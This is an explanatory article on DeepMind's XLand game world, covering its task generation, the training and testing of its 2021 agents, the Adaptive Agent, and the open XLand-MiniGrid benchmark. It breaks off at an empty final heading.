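# XLand: DeepMind's procedurally generated game world for training general agents

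## What is XLand, and how does it generate its tasks?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built it so that one agent (a program that chooses a player's actions) could train on a vast number of different tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand and the first agents to train there.

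XLand's agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The designer expresses the goal through the reward. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), an agent in a maze loses one point per time step, so it loses the fewest points by taking the shortest path. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In XLand, a neural network computes these probabilities.

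By 2021, reinforcement learning had produced very strong players of single games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. But each game needed its own training run and its own network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's announcement accompanying the XLand paper, names a lack of training data as a major cause of this limitation, counting each separate task as one data point. Designing a million games by hand is impractical, so the team wrote a program to generate them.

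The shortage had also weakened testing. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that much research evaluated a policy in the same environment it had trained in, where memorising and learning look alike. Zero-shot generalisation is performance on an unseen task with no practice on it. Fine-tuning is more lenient because the trained network first gets some further training on the new task. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark had already generated new video-game levels for zero-shot tests, and agents that had mastered a hundred levels, or even a thousand, still did badly on new ones. But Procgen changed only the level and kept the goal of the game the same, as the LessWrong explainer *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained* notes, whereas XLand varies both.

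### From a landscape to a task

Every task starts from a world, which consists of the landscape, the movable objects, the players' positions and their gadgets. The landscape is a rectangular grid of tiles inside four walls, with flat floors at six heights, ramps between them and some diagonal pieces. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills the grid one cell at a time. After drawing each tile, it rules out any that would no longer fit in the remaining cells. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playing area. The generator then places up to three players on it, along with objects in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab). Each player carries one gadget. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started.

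How hard a goal is depends largely on the world. A player whose goal is to be near a purple sphere can stand still if it starts beside one. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if the sphere is rolling down a slope, the player has to intercept it, perhaps with the freeze gadget.

The team used an evolutionary process to generate landscapes that are hard to cross. They trained an agent whose goal was always to get near a particular yellow object, using a set of worlds that at first contained only a single open room. The program repeatedly mutated a world from the set and kept the mutant only if the agent scored in at least one, but fewer than half, of 100 attempts. As the agent improved, the new worlds that met this test had long routes, forks and paths narrow enough to fall off.

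XLand defines success using predicates, which are statements about the simulation that are true or false at each moment. Each predicate applies one of four relations to objects, players and floors. *Near* means at most one metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall). *On* means touching the top of a floor of a given colour. *See* means having something in view, and *hold* means carrying an object with the player's beam. These relations yield 212 predicates, and each has a negation.

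A goal joins predicates with AND to form options, and joins options with OR. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, OR to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The player earns a reward of 1 at each time step when at least one option is wholly true, and 0 otherwise. Any formula in AND, OR and NOT can be rewritten in this form, though the result is sometimes long. "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes four options, one more than the maximum in the paper's test games.

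One goal for each player makes a game. A world, a game and the policies of the other players, the co-players, make a task, which Stooke and colleagues write as

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)),

where w is the world, each g is a goal and each π is a co-player's policy. The co-players belong in the definition because they can change the best course of action completely. Suppose two players both want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player takes the purple one and walks away, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the co-player tags on sight, the agent may do better to hide, or to tag first.

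The agent receives a first-person colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, a few readings about its own movement and anything it is holding, and its own goal. DeepMind calls the goal a text description, but the network receives it as a coded matrix of options and predicates. The agent never receives the other players' goals. Its policy doesn't receive the reward either, which is used only for training, so the agent has to infer from its observations whether it has succeeded. A run lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes in real time, so the highest conceivable score is 900.

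### Two games worked by hand

In one of the paper's simplest games, player 1 must hold a yellow sphere and player 2 must be near a yellow pyramid. Each condition is a predicate that can be true or false, so the game has four predicate states.

| Player 1 holds the yellow sphere | Player 2 is near the yellow pyramid | Who earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | nobody |
| yes | no | player 1 |
| no | yes | player 2 |
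| yes | yes | both |

Exploration difficulty is the fraction of states in which nobody earns a reward, here 1/4. Cooperativeness is the fraction of the other three states in which everybody earns a reward, 1/3, and competitiveness is the remainder, 2/3. Neither player has any reason to obstruct the other, but competitiveness measures only how often their rewards fail to coincide.

Hide and seek needs a single predicate:

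- Player 1 (seeker): see(me, opponent)
- Player 2 (hider): not(see(opponent, me))

For the hider, "opponent" means the seeker, so the second goal is the negation of the first. In each of the two states, only one player earns a reward. Exploration difficulty and cooperativeness are both 0, and competitiveness is 1.

These fractions give every predicate state equal weight, but some states are physically less likely than others. Stooke and colleagues describe a puzzle with three cubes in which black must be near purple, yellow must be near purple, and black must not be near yellow. One of the eight predicate states satisfies this. In the simulation, however, the cubes have to lie roughly in a row with purple in the middle, and far fewer than one in eight of all possible arrangements meet that condition.

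Goals drawn at random almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the generator takes a random pair of goals and edits them towards a target competitiveness and balance. It flips, adds or removes a predicate, or copies an option from the other player's goal, and keeps the edit that brings the game closest to the targets. Balance is a stand-in for fairness, defined as the highest cooperativeness that recolouring the objects in the game's goals could produce.

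### How large the space is, and how smooth

DeepMind estimated that a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes. This counts only landscapes whose ramps connect properly and in which a player can get from any point to any other across at least half the area. The researchers couldn't count these exactly, so they calculated a lower bound. They gave one of six heights to every second tile in each direction, 25 tiles in all, and estimated from 200,000 random samples that about 0.07 per cent of the resulting landscapes formed a single connected region. That gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ landscapes, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ after division by the eight rotations and reflections, so the published figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

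The count of over 10³⁷ two-player games is based on goals with three options of three predicates each, chosen from about 200 predicates. It also relies on the assumption that players can satisfy each predicate independently of the others. This makes the count too high, since a world's only black sphere, for example, cannot lie on two distant floors at once. Many of the games also differ only in the colour of an object.

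DeepMind wanted the task space to be smooth as well as large, so that practice on one task would help an agent learn others. In a smooth space, a small change to a world or a game changes its properties only a little. To test this for landscapes, the team altered tiles up to 30 times and compared the lengths of the shortest paths before and after. The change in path length stayed within a bound roughly proportional to the change in the terrain.

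The space of games is smooth because an edit that changes a player's reward in some share of the predicate states can change exploration difficulty by at most that share. Suppose player 2 in the game above must now be near the pyramid *while player 1 holds the sphere*. The reward changes in one of the four states, and exploration difficulty goes from 1/4 to 1/2. A game with six independent predicates has 64 states, so edits to it can have much smaller effects.

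During training, the generator can therefore move in small steps from a task the agent sometimes completes to a slightly different one. But small changes to a task's components can greatly change its difficulty, as DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement. For example, removing the only ramp, or replacing an idle co-player with one that tags on sight, may make an easy task hopeless.

DeepMind kept the physics, the controls, the form of the observations and the workings of the gadgets the same in every task, because it wanted consistency alongside the variety. (XLand 2.0, the 2023 version, adds production rules, which replace some objects with others.) The small vocabulary of predicates is also fixed. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, discussed this limit in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter. His rule of thumb is that a network can handle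 new values of a feature if that feature varied enough in training, so an agent that has met many goals in many landscapes should handle new goals of the same type. But he expected it to fail on a goal outside the predicate language, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", because nothing in training could have taught it what "all" means.

### Scoring an agent across thousands of games

DeepMind's researchers rejected average reward as a measure of ability because games differ enormously in how much reward they offer. A player who only has to stay where it starts can collect reward at all 900 steps, while one who must take a cube from an opponent may collect it at very few. Games with more available reward would therefore dominate the average, and an agent's total failure on a small class of games would barely change it. Judging agents by their worst game would not work either, because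 a single impossible task would give all of them zero.

DeepMind's alternative, normalised score percentiles, first divides an agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best achievable score. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the estimate is the score of the best mixture of existing agents. DeepMind computes this mixture as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent in the pool could improve on it by deviating. The normalised scores are then sorted from worst to best and read off at every whole percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers from the worst game to the median. The percentile at which the numbers rise above zero gives the agent's participation, the share of tasks on which it obtains any reward.

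One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more, a condition called Pareto dominance. Suppose agent A has a normalised score of 0.4 on each of ten games, while agent B has 1.0 on four and 0 on six. Both average 0.4, but A is better because B scores 0 at every percentile from 0 to 50, while A scores 0.4. If the percentiles above 50 also counted, B would lead at the highest ones and neither agent would dominate. Some pairs still can't be ranked. For example, an agent with 0.3 on its worst game and 0.6 at the median is neither better nor worse than A.

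A normalised score of 1 means that an agent matches the best mixture of agents in DeepMind's pool, and a new agent can score higher. The calculation uses no human results. A weak pool would inflate the scores. The estimate of the best score rises during training as better agents join the pool, but DeepMind kept the pool fixed for the test results.

The test set has 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with each of seven co-players. One co-player stands still, one acts at random, and the rest are agents that had trained on simpler versions of the tasks. The games have two or three players and use at most six different predicates, few enough for a person to grasp quickly, and they cover the range of competitiveness and balance evenly. The training program rejected any world or game that appeared in the test set, including test games with the colours swapped. But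 much the same procedure generated the training tasks, so the test mostly measures how well an agent handles new combinations of familiar parts.

It is also hard to tell at a glance what a generated task demands. Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely wholly on procedural generation for this reason, and recommend adding factors that the experimenter controls. DeepMind's team wrote 42 further tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These include hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and physical problems such as keeping a sphere, without holding it, from rolling to the bottom of a slope. A few use terrain that the world generator cannot produce, such as an upper floor with no ramp leading to it.

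## How were the 2021 agents trained, and how well did they play games they had never seen?

A beginner would learn nothing from most tasks that XLand can produce. An agent that never earns a reward can't tell which actions are better, and an agent learns little from a task it has already mastered. Stooke and colleagues therefore nested three training loops. In the innermost loop, reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's network every few seconds. In the middle loop, which works over hours, a filter chooses each agent's training tasks, and copies of stronger agents replace weaker ones. In the outermost loop, which works over days, the team starts a new generation of agents that begin by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

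### A value for every option

The innermost loop uses V-MPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the network had predicted. The network predicts the value of the agent's situation, meaning the reward expected from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away (about 13 seconds) counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one.

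The camera image and movement readings went into a recurrent network, which carried information from one step to the next, such as where a cube was before it went out of view. The goal entered only after this network. A small predictor then estimated which of the goal's predicates were currently true. During training, the simulator supplied the correct answers, so the agent was trained directly to recognise whether the conditions in its goal held.

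The goal-attention module (GOAT) then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, as if that option were the only one, and estimates a value each time. The design rests on a fact about perfect play, which is that an extra option can never lower the best achievable score:

V\*(g) ≥ max V\*(gᵢ),

where V\* is the value under the best possible policy, g is the whole goal and each gᵢ is one of its options. A player who may either hold a purple sphere or stand near a yellow cube can always ignore the cube. So if the network values one option above the whole goal, something is wrong with its estimate or its policy. GOAT then shifts the agent's internal state towards the one it would have if it were pursuing that option alone, and training pulls the estimate for the whole goal up to match. In the final agent, the estimates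 respected the inequality about 90 per cent of the time.

One recorded run shows how the module works. The agent had three options and could at first see only a black pyramid and an orange floor, so its estimate for the whole goal followed its estimate for putting the pyramid on that floor. About 2.5 seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for placing the pyramid near the sphere jumped, and the agent carried the pyramid there instead. The researchers had built the comparison between options into the network, so the agent discovered less by itself than the run suggests.

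Keeping the goal out of the memory also helped the agent cope when its goal changed partway through a run, which had never happened in training. The team tested this on 500 simple tasks with idle co-players. The agent whose goal was swapped scored almost exactly as well as one that started afresh with the new goal.

### Three tests for a training task

The middle loop begins with dynamic task generation, XLand's automatic curriculum. A program proposes a task at random. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each play it ten times. The task enters the agent's training set only if it passes three tests, shown here with Stooke and colleagues' example thresholds.

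| Purpose | Condition | Meaning with the sample thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Reject tasks that are too easy | Pr(agent's score > 450) < 0.1 | The agent never exceeds 450 in ten runs |
| Reject tasks that are too hard | Pr(agent's score > random policy's score + 2) > 0.9 | The agent beats the random policy by more than 2 in all ten runs |
| Reject tasks that luck can solve | Random policy's average score < 5 | Random actions earn almost nothing |

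Suppose a task asks the agent to put a black cube on an orange floor. The random policy scores 0 in all ten runs, and the agent's scores range from 20 to 310, so the task passes all three tests. If the agent had scored 0 in one run, its share of clear wins would have been exactly 0.9. The share must be above 0.9, so the program would have rejected the task as too hard. A few billion steps later, the agent may reach 460 in one of its runs, which would make the same task too easy.

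Actual training began with looser settings. A task was acceptable if, out of ten runs, the agent beat the random policy by the required margin in at least one and scored 375 or less in at least one.

The best thresholds for a beginner are unlikely to suit an expert, so the team used population-based training to adjust them. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, the program looked for a pair in which one agent did at least as well as the other at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of normalised score, and more than 1 per cent better on the three combined. It then copied the stronger agent's network weights, thresholds and current training tasks to the weaker one, and made small random changes to about half of the copied settings. These comparisons used a validation set, separate from the test tasks. In the first two generations, the program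 compared participation instead of scores.

The mix of tasks that passed the filter changed as the agents improved, although nobody had specified which kinds of task it should prefer. From the third generation on, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer options per goal, and more predicates had to change before the agent received any reward. According to DeepMind, each agent of the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. Its training lasted 200 billion steps, which would take more than 800 years in real time.

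### Self reward-play and the five generations

At the very start even a well-filtered set of tasks gives an agent little to go on. For the first two generations the team therefore replaced the normal reward with one they called self reward-play. The agent earned a point whenever its goal changed from false to true *or* from true to false:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

where rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t. An agent whose goal is to hold a purple sphere scores once when it picks the sphere up, once when it lets go, and again when it picks it up once more.

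This helps exploration because the policy does not receive its reward as an input. Under the ordinary rule, an agent that might already be in a rewarding state risks losing reward by touching anything, so it learns to leave things alone. Under self reward-play, it earns nothing by standing still. Each success also sets a new goal that is probably within reach, since the agent only has to undo what it just did. The learning algorithm ignores everything after the next change, which pushes the agent to make that change as quickly as possible.

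However, such an agent has no reason to keep a goal true. The best agent of generation 2 earned some reward on 91 per cent of the test tasks, but its normalised score at the 10th percentile was only 23 per cent. The team went back to the ordinary reward from generation 3.

Each new generation learned from the last by distillation. For the first 4 billion steps, training penalized a new network for any difference between its action probabilities and those of the previous generation's best agent, except when the new agent had just received a reward. The teacher thus guided the search for a rewarding state, while the student could learn on its own how to stay there. This must have mattered most in generation 3, whose teacher had learned to abandon a goal as soon as it was met. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of co-players for later generations.

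### Scores on the test tasks

| Test measure | Best agent of generation 2 | Best agent of generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The large gain at the 10th percentile means that the later agents were competent on tasks where their predecessors had barely scored. A median of 112 per cent means that, on the median task, the agent earned 12 per cent more than the best mixture of older agents from the fixed pool, for example 448 against 400.

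The final agent scored nothing on about 5 per cent of the test tasks, and no other agent scored on them either. Stooke and colleagues judged these tasks impossible even for a human. Nearly all of them required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or to put a co-player on a particular floor, which an unwilling co-player can prevent. In one task, a rare physics bug had put a needed object out of reach. The final agent scored above zero on every other test task.

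That result is broad, but the standard is low, since an agent rewarded on one step out of 900 counts as participating. The excluded tasks all require the agent to control another player, which it could not do in the hand-authored tasks even when the co-player was easy to lead.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them and trained again for 20 billion steps, in a setup like that of generation 3. They measured the normalised score at the 10th percentile. Without population-based training, the best agent's score fell by about 20 per cent. Also replacing GOAT with a simpler network lowered the score by about another 30 per cent. Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65 per cent, the largest drop from removing any single part.

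The choice of tasks mattered even more at the beginning. Agents that started from scratch with both the filter and self reward-play reached 84 per cent participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either one lowered participation considerably, and agents with neither learned no meaningful policy. The team also kept training generation 4 to see whether longer training would do as well as a fresh start, but generation 5 overtook it.

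### Capture the flag, hide and seek, and a row of cubes

The final agent averaged 585 points on the 42 hand-authored tasks. Scores could not exceed 900, so this was at least 65 per cent of the best possible score. The agent got some reward in 36 of the tasks.

In capture the flag, a player must bring the opponent's cube to its own base while its own cube is there too. The best generation 4 agent could reach the opponent's base but often failed to find its way back, while the generation 5 agent usually returned. As the hider in hide and seek, the generation 4 agent moved erratically. The generation 5 agent moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and across to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go round. In a task about keeping a sphere from rolling down a slope, the generation 4 agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, and collected reward only while it fell.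 The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope and often managed to pin it between its body and the wall for the rest of the run.

The agent had never trained on these games, but it had trained on many of their parts. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay unseen. The agent had trained on games in which its own goal was to see the other player, but the other player's goal in those games was something else. To trace how the agent got better at hide and seek, the researchers took 13 snapshots of the generation 5 agent and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, although the agent had never trained against any of them.

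The same method revealed changes in how the agent treated co-players. When the agent could use either of two spheres and its co-player needed one of them, later snapshots of the agent more often took the other one, though this did not reliably earn them more reward. In a version of Chicken, a game in which both players lose out if neither gives way, as training went on the agent cooperated more with copies of itself and dominated its early snapshots more. The simplest explanation Stooke and colleagues offer is that cooperation takes two capable players.

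In the most discussed run, the agent improvised a ramp. It had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to, a situation that never occurred in training. It circled the block and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab happened to land with one edge on the upper floor. The agent fixed the slab in place with its freeze gadget, its value estimate rose sharply, and it walked up.

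It is unclear whether this counts as tool use. The agent exploited a useful arrangement once it existed, and freezing the slab at the right moment is hard to attribute to luck. DeepMind also published recordings in which agents use objects in other ways to reach the same pyramid. But there is little sign that the agent planned a ramp. The researchers say that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp, or just a habit of stirring things up when nothing else works. Recordings of successes also don't show how often the agent failed. In a hand-authored task that required it to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor, it never scored.

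"Experimentation" raises a similar difficulty. The main example is a puzzle in which three cubes must lie roughly in a row with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all the cubes together. At about 10 seconds it turned to look at them, then rearranged them, and it repeated this until it stumbled on the right arrangement at about 50 seconds. It then looked again and left the cubes alone.

The stopping is the most informative part, because the agent received no reward signal to show that it was done. From the network's internal activity, the team could tell rewarding states from unrewarding ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy, counting both kinds equally. The training explains much of this, since the predicate predictor had learned from correct values supplied by the simulator. Self reward-play is also a plausible source of the shuffling, as it had rewarded the agent's ancestors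 for repeatedly changing the state of the world.

So the puzzle is evidence of "experimentation" in the sense of trial and error with a check for success, but not evidence that the agent chose a move in order to learn from the result. DeepMind was also cautious in its announcement, writing that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently.

### What the agent could not do

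Three of the six hand-authored tasks on which the agent never scored required it to move another player. In two of them, the co-player's policy was to follow the agent, so the agent only had to lead it to the target floor. But the agent cannot see a co-player's goal. To discover that this one follows, it would have had to vary its own movements and watch the response, and Stooke and colleagues state that it does not do this. The training filter probably made the problem worse. Co-players in training had their own goals, and a task in which the agent could never move them would have failed the filter's comparison with a random policy. The agent would then have had almost no practice influencing other players.

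The agent also failed a task in which it had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach an object. It walked into the chasm and could not get out. Players could escape from anywhere in the training worlds, so a fall had at most forced the agent to take a detour. It did get some reward when the gap was narrower.

The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. Throwing objects around can produce a single ramp by chance, and the agent then only needs to notice it. But random throwing is very unlikely to put several ramps in the right places one after another within two minutes. No training task had required building even one ramp, because the generator made sure that players could reach everything they needed.

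### Thirty minutes of further training

To test whether such gaps were permanent, the researchers trained the final agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes on their hardware, on individual hand-authored tasks. They left out population-based training and the task filter and did not adjust any settings. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps.

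| Agent | Average score as a share of the 900-point ceiling |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

On most of these tasks, the agents trained from scratch never scored. The fine-tuned agent improved on every task and learned to lead the follower to the target floor in the easier of the two versions. The same network could learn this skill, so it had evidently failed there earlier because it lacked relevant practice.

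The average improvement per task was 340 per cent, which sounds larger than a rise from 39 to 77 per cent of the ceiling because tasks with very low starting scores dominate the average. The comparison with training from scratch leaves out the 200 billion steps that the final agent had already taken. The experiment does show that this earlier training carries over to tasks the agent had never met, with only one further step for every 2,000 already taken. For a single task, though, 100 million steps is about 111,000 complete runs, or five months of play in real time.

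## How does the Adaptive Agent learn unfamiliar rules within minutes, and can outsiders test the idea?

The 2021 agent could learn a task it had failed, but only through another 100 million training steps, which changed its network's weights. A person with an unfamiliar puzzle usually makes progress within a few attempts. DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), also improves over a handful of attempts, without further training. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

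To test such an agent, the team needed tasks that nobody could solve reliably at first sight. XLand 2.0 provides them through production rules. Each rule has a condition (a predicate) and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the listed objects appear. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. If the list is empty, the objects vanish and nothing replaces them.

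The game can hide these rules in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, so the agent is told only that a rule exists. It can hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. Or it can hide the relation, so the agent is told which objects matter but not whether to hold them, look at them or bring them together. The agent is always told its goal, which in XLand 2.0 is a single predicate or its negation.

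The task generator works backwards from the goal. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to produce the objects required for the goal. Then it adds up to ten distractor objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up a needed object and create nothing useful. An agent that triggers every rule it can find will therefore often make its task unsolvable.

### Remembering what went wrong

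In the hand-authored task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules creates the cube when the player sets up the right situation, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape has one-way drops and blocks much of the view.

Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the task, and then the world resets. In its first trial or two, AdA tries different combinations of objects and either finds the solution or reaches the dead end. In later trials, it chooses the correct objects and combines them with less wasted movement. When given eight trials, it scores nearly as well in the last one as a copy of AdA trained on the hand-authored tasks.

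AdA can learn unfamiliar rules within minutes because DeepMind trained it by meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), in which an agent trains across many tasks to learn how to learn new ones. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the work leading up to AdA, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) distinguish two families of methods. Gradient-based methods produce starting weights that need only a little further training for a new task. AdA belongs to the memory-based family, in which the weights stay fixed after training and the agent learns a new task by using what it holds in memory.

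The Adaptive Agent (AdA) trains in episodes of one to six trials of the same task, and its memory carries over from each trial to the next. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward over the whole episode. If combining two objects makes them vanish in the first trial, an agent that remembers this and avoids combining them in the second gets more reward than one that repeats the mistake, so training favours weights that make use of the memory. AdA also receives its latest reward as an input, which the 2021 agents did not, so it can distinguish attempts that worked from those that failed.

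Bauer and colleagues call the result "hypothesis-driven" exploration. AdA does change its behaviour after a failure, which the 2021 agent's shuffling of cubes did not demonstrate. But one of their tests gives a reason not to take the phrase too literally. AdA's input includes the number of trials left, so with eight trials it could use the first to gather information. Yet its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight, which suggests that it did not give up early reward to explore. This may be the best policy for these tasks. The researchers also suggest that training may have discouraged such a trade-off, because reward in every trial counted and later reward counted for less.

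### Memory, curriculum and a smaller teacher

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that stores its internal activity from earlier steps and can use whatever is relevant to the current one. In the standard setup, this memory covers 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. The learning algorithm, Muesli, also trains the network to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities up to four steps ahead.

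The curriculum keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks with high estimated regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best achievable score, so the program uses the errors in the network's value predictions instead:

|rₜ + γ·v(t+1) − v(t)|,

where r is the reward, v the predicted value and γ the discount for delay. If the network predicts 20 points, receives nothing and then predicts only 5, the error is about 15. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn from the task. Only errors in the last trial count, because surprises are normal while an agent is still exploring. A new task enters the archive if its estimated regret exceeds the lowest one there.

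AdA spent its first 4 billion steps imitating a smaller teacher while also learning from reward. The team trained this teacher from scratch, without the self reward-play or population-based training used in 2021.

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters (adjustable weights), 169 million of them in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Training the teacher took a week. The agent then trained for four weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips and was still improving when training ended.

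### How AdA compared with human players

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. They gave it between 1 and 13 trials and counted only its score in the last one. More trials raised the score on over 80 per cent of the tasks, and the gain from the first trial to the second was especially large. This ability to improve did not lower AdA's score on the first trial, which matched that of an agent trained only on single trials.

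For the human comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-authored tasks after practising on 23 others. People can't clear their memories between episodes, so each person played a given task with only one number of trials. Each combination of task and number of trials had an average of 19 results. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials about as steeply as the players' did, and sometimes more so.

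The comparison measures how quickly AdA and the human players improved during the test. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than 400 years of play in XLand, so the comparison doesn't show that it learns from as little total experience as a person. The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores and makes the comparison of skill less reliable. The researchers therefore also plotted each group's results relative to its own maximum, which makes the rates of improvement easier to compare but hides any difference in skill.

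The scores also depend on AdA itself, because a score of 1 means matching the reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks, and that copy may fall well short of perfect play. It failed on Spacer Tool, a task in which the player must bring together two objects that are destroyed if the player lifts them or touches them with its body. The solution is to push them with a third object. Human players solved the task, but AdA failed regardless of the number of trials. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks.

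Demonstrations did not fix this failure. An expert played the first trial while AdA's memory recorded everything, and then AdA took control. This helped on short routes and on tasks with one or two rules to trigger, although AdA had never trained with demonstrations. On Spacer Tool, a successful human demonstration made no difference. Conversely, AdA solved a task on a high plateau that the human players could not, probably because it required precise control.

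DeepMind trained a separate AdA with 533 million parameters, partly on tasks in which two players share a goal. In one hand-authored task, an opaque wall separates the players, who have to pass objects over it in a particular order. Two copies of the agent improved at this task with more trials. In general, two copies scored far higher together than one copy did with a randomly acting partner.

### Which ingredients mattered

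| What the researchers varied | Effect on AdA's scores |
|---|---|
| Type of memory | A plain recurrent network could not adapt. Adding attention (the ability to look back at stored activity) recovered most of the gap to Transformer-XL |
| Choice of training tasks | Replaying high-regret tasks worked best, followed by an updated version of the 2021 filter. Random choice was far behind |
| Transformer size, 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks scored higher after the same number of steps, especially with many trials |
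| Memory length, 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories scored higher, even when a shorter one could already hold the whole episode |
| Task pool, 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the larger of two networks gained more from it |

Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting. The team did repeat one configuration five times and found little variation.

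The benefit of size depends partly on how much computation is available. When the researchers gave every network the same total computation, the best had about 57 million Transformer parameters, because the 265-million-parameter network could train for only 5 billion steps, compared with 23 billion for the smaller one. Inefficient code for choosing actions may explain part of this result. When the researchers counted only the computation spent on learning, larger networks still performed better.

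The other condition is distillation. In the two-player setup, a 265-million-parameter Transformer trained from scratch did much worse than a 23-million-parameter one trained the same way. After imitating a 23-million-parameter teacher for 4 billion steps, the larger network clearly did better than the smaller one with the same help. The teacher had trained for 22 billion steps, but this extra experience doesn't explain the whole effect. In another test, a student outperformed its equally large teacher even when the researchers added the teacher's training steps to the student's total. They suspect that a network learns poor internal representations early in training, and that a student with a good teacher avoids them.

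How much a larger network helps also depends on how varied the tasks are. When every training world was a single empty room, performance fell in networks with more than 42 million Transformer parameters. With varied landscapes, scores kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The two groups had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain all of the difference.

### A version that others can run

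DeepMind never released XLand, and few laboratories could devote five weeks of TPU time to one agent. So Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), most of them at T-Bank and the research institute AIRI, built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free suite of grid worlds with production rules. An agent moves between tiles, turns, opens doors, and picks up and puts down objects. It normally receives the type and colour of nearby tiles as codes instead of a camera image.

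Each task is a tree with the goal at its root and production rules below it. In one example, the agent must put a red circle next to a green circle, but it first has to make the red circle by putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square. A deeper tree would require the agent to make the pyramid or the square first. Distractor rules create dead ends. If the agent puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, it loses the square, and because there is only one of each object, it can't complete the task until the next trial.

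XLand-MiniGrid is simpler than XLand 2.0 in most respects. It has no physics, co-players or varied terrain, and a rule can create only one object. But it is harder in two ways. By default it hides the goal as well as the rules, whereas AdA always knows its goal. It also moves the objects at every reset, so an agent has to remember what they do. AdA can instead reuse a route it has found, because objects in XLand 2.0 start each trial in the same places.

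The main attraction is speed. A simple agent can train at about a million steps per second on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), while AdA averaged about 41,000 on its 64 TPU chips. Nikulin and colleagues also published four benchmarks, called trivial, small, medium and high in order of increasing difficulty. Each has a million sets of goals, rules and starting objects, and the two hardest also come in versions with three million.

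These benchmarks were hard for the researchers' own baseline, a recurrent network trained by meta-RL. On the high benchmark, it was still well below optimal after a trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, the network did much worse on those types than on familiar ones, even on the trivial benchmark.

These results don't refute AdA, because the baseline had no Transformer, curriculum or distillation, and DeepMind had already found that plain recurrent networks fail to adapt in XLand 2.0. The trillion-step run does show that experience alone cannot make up for those missing parts.

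### Results up to 2026

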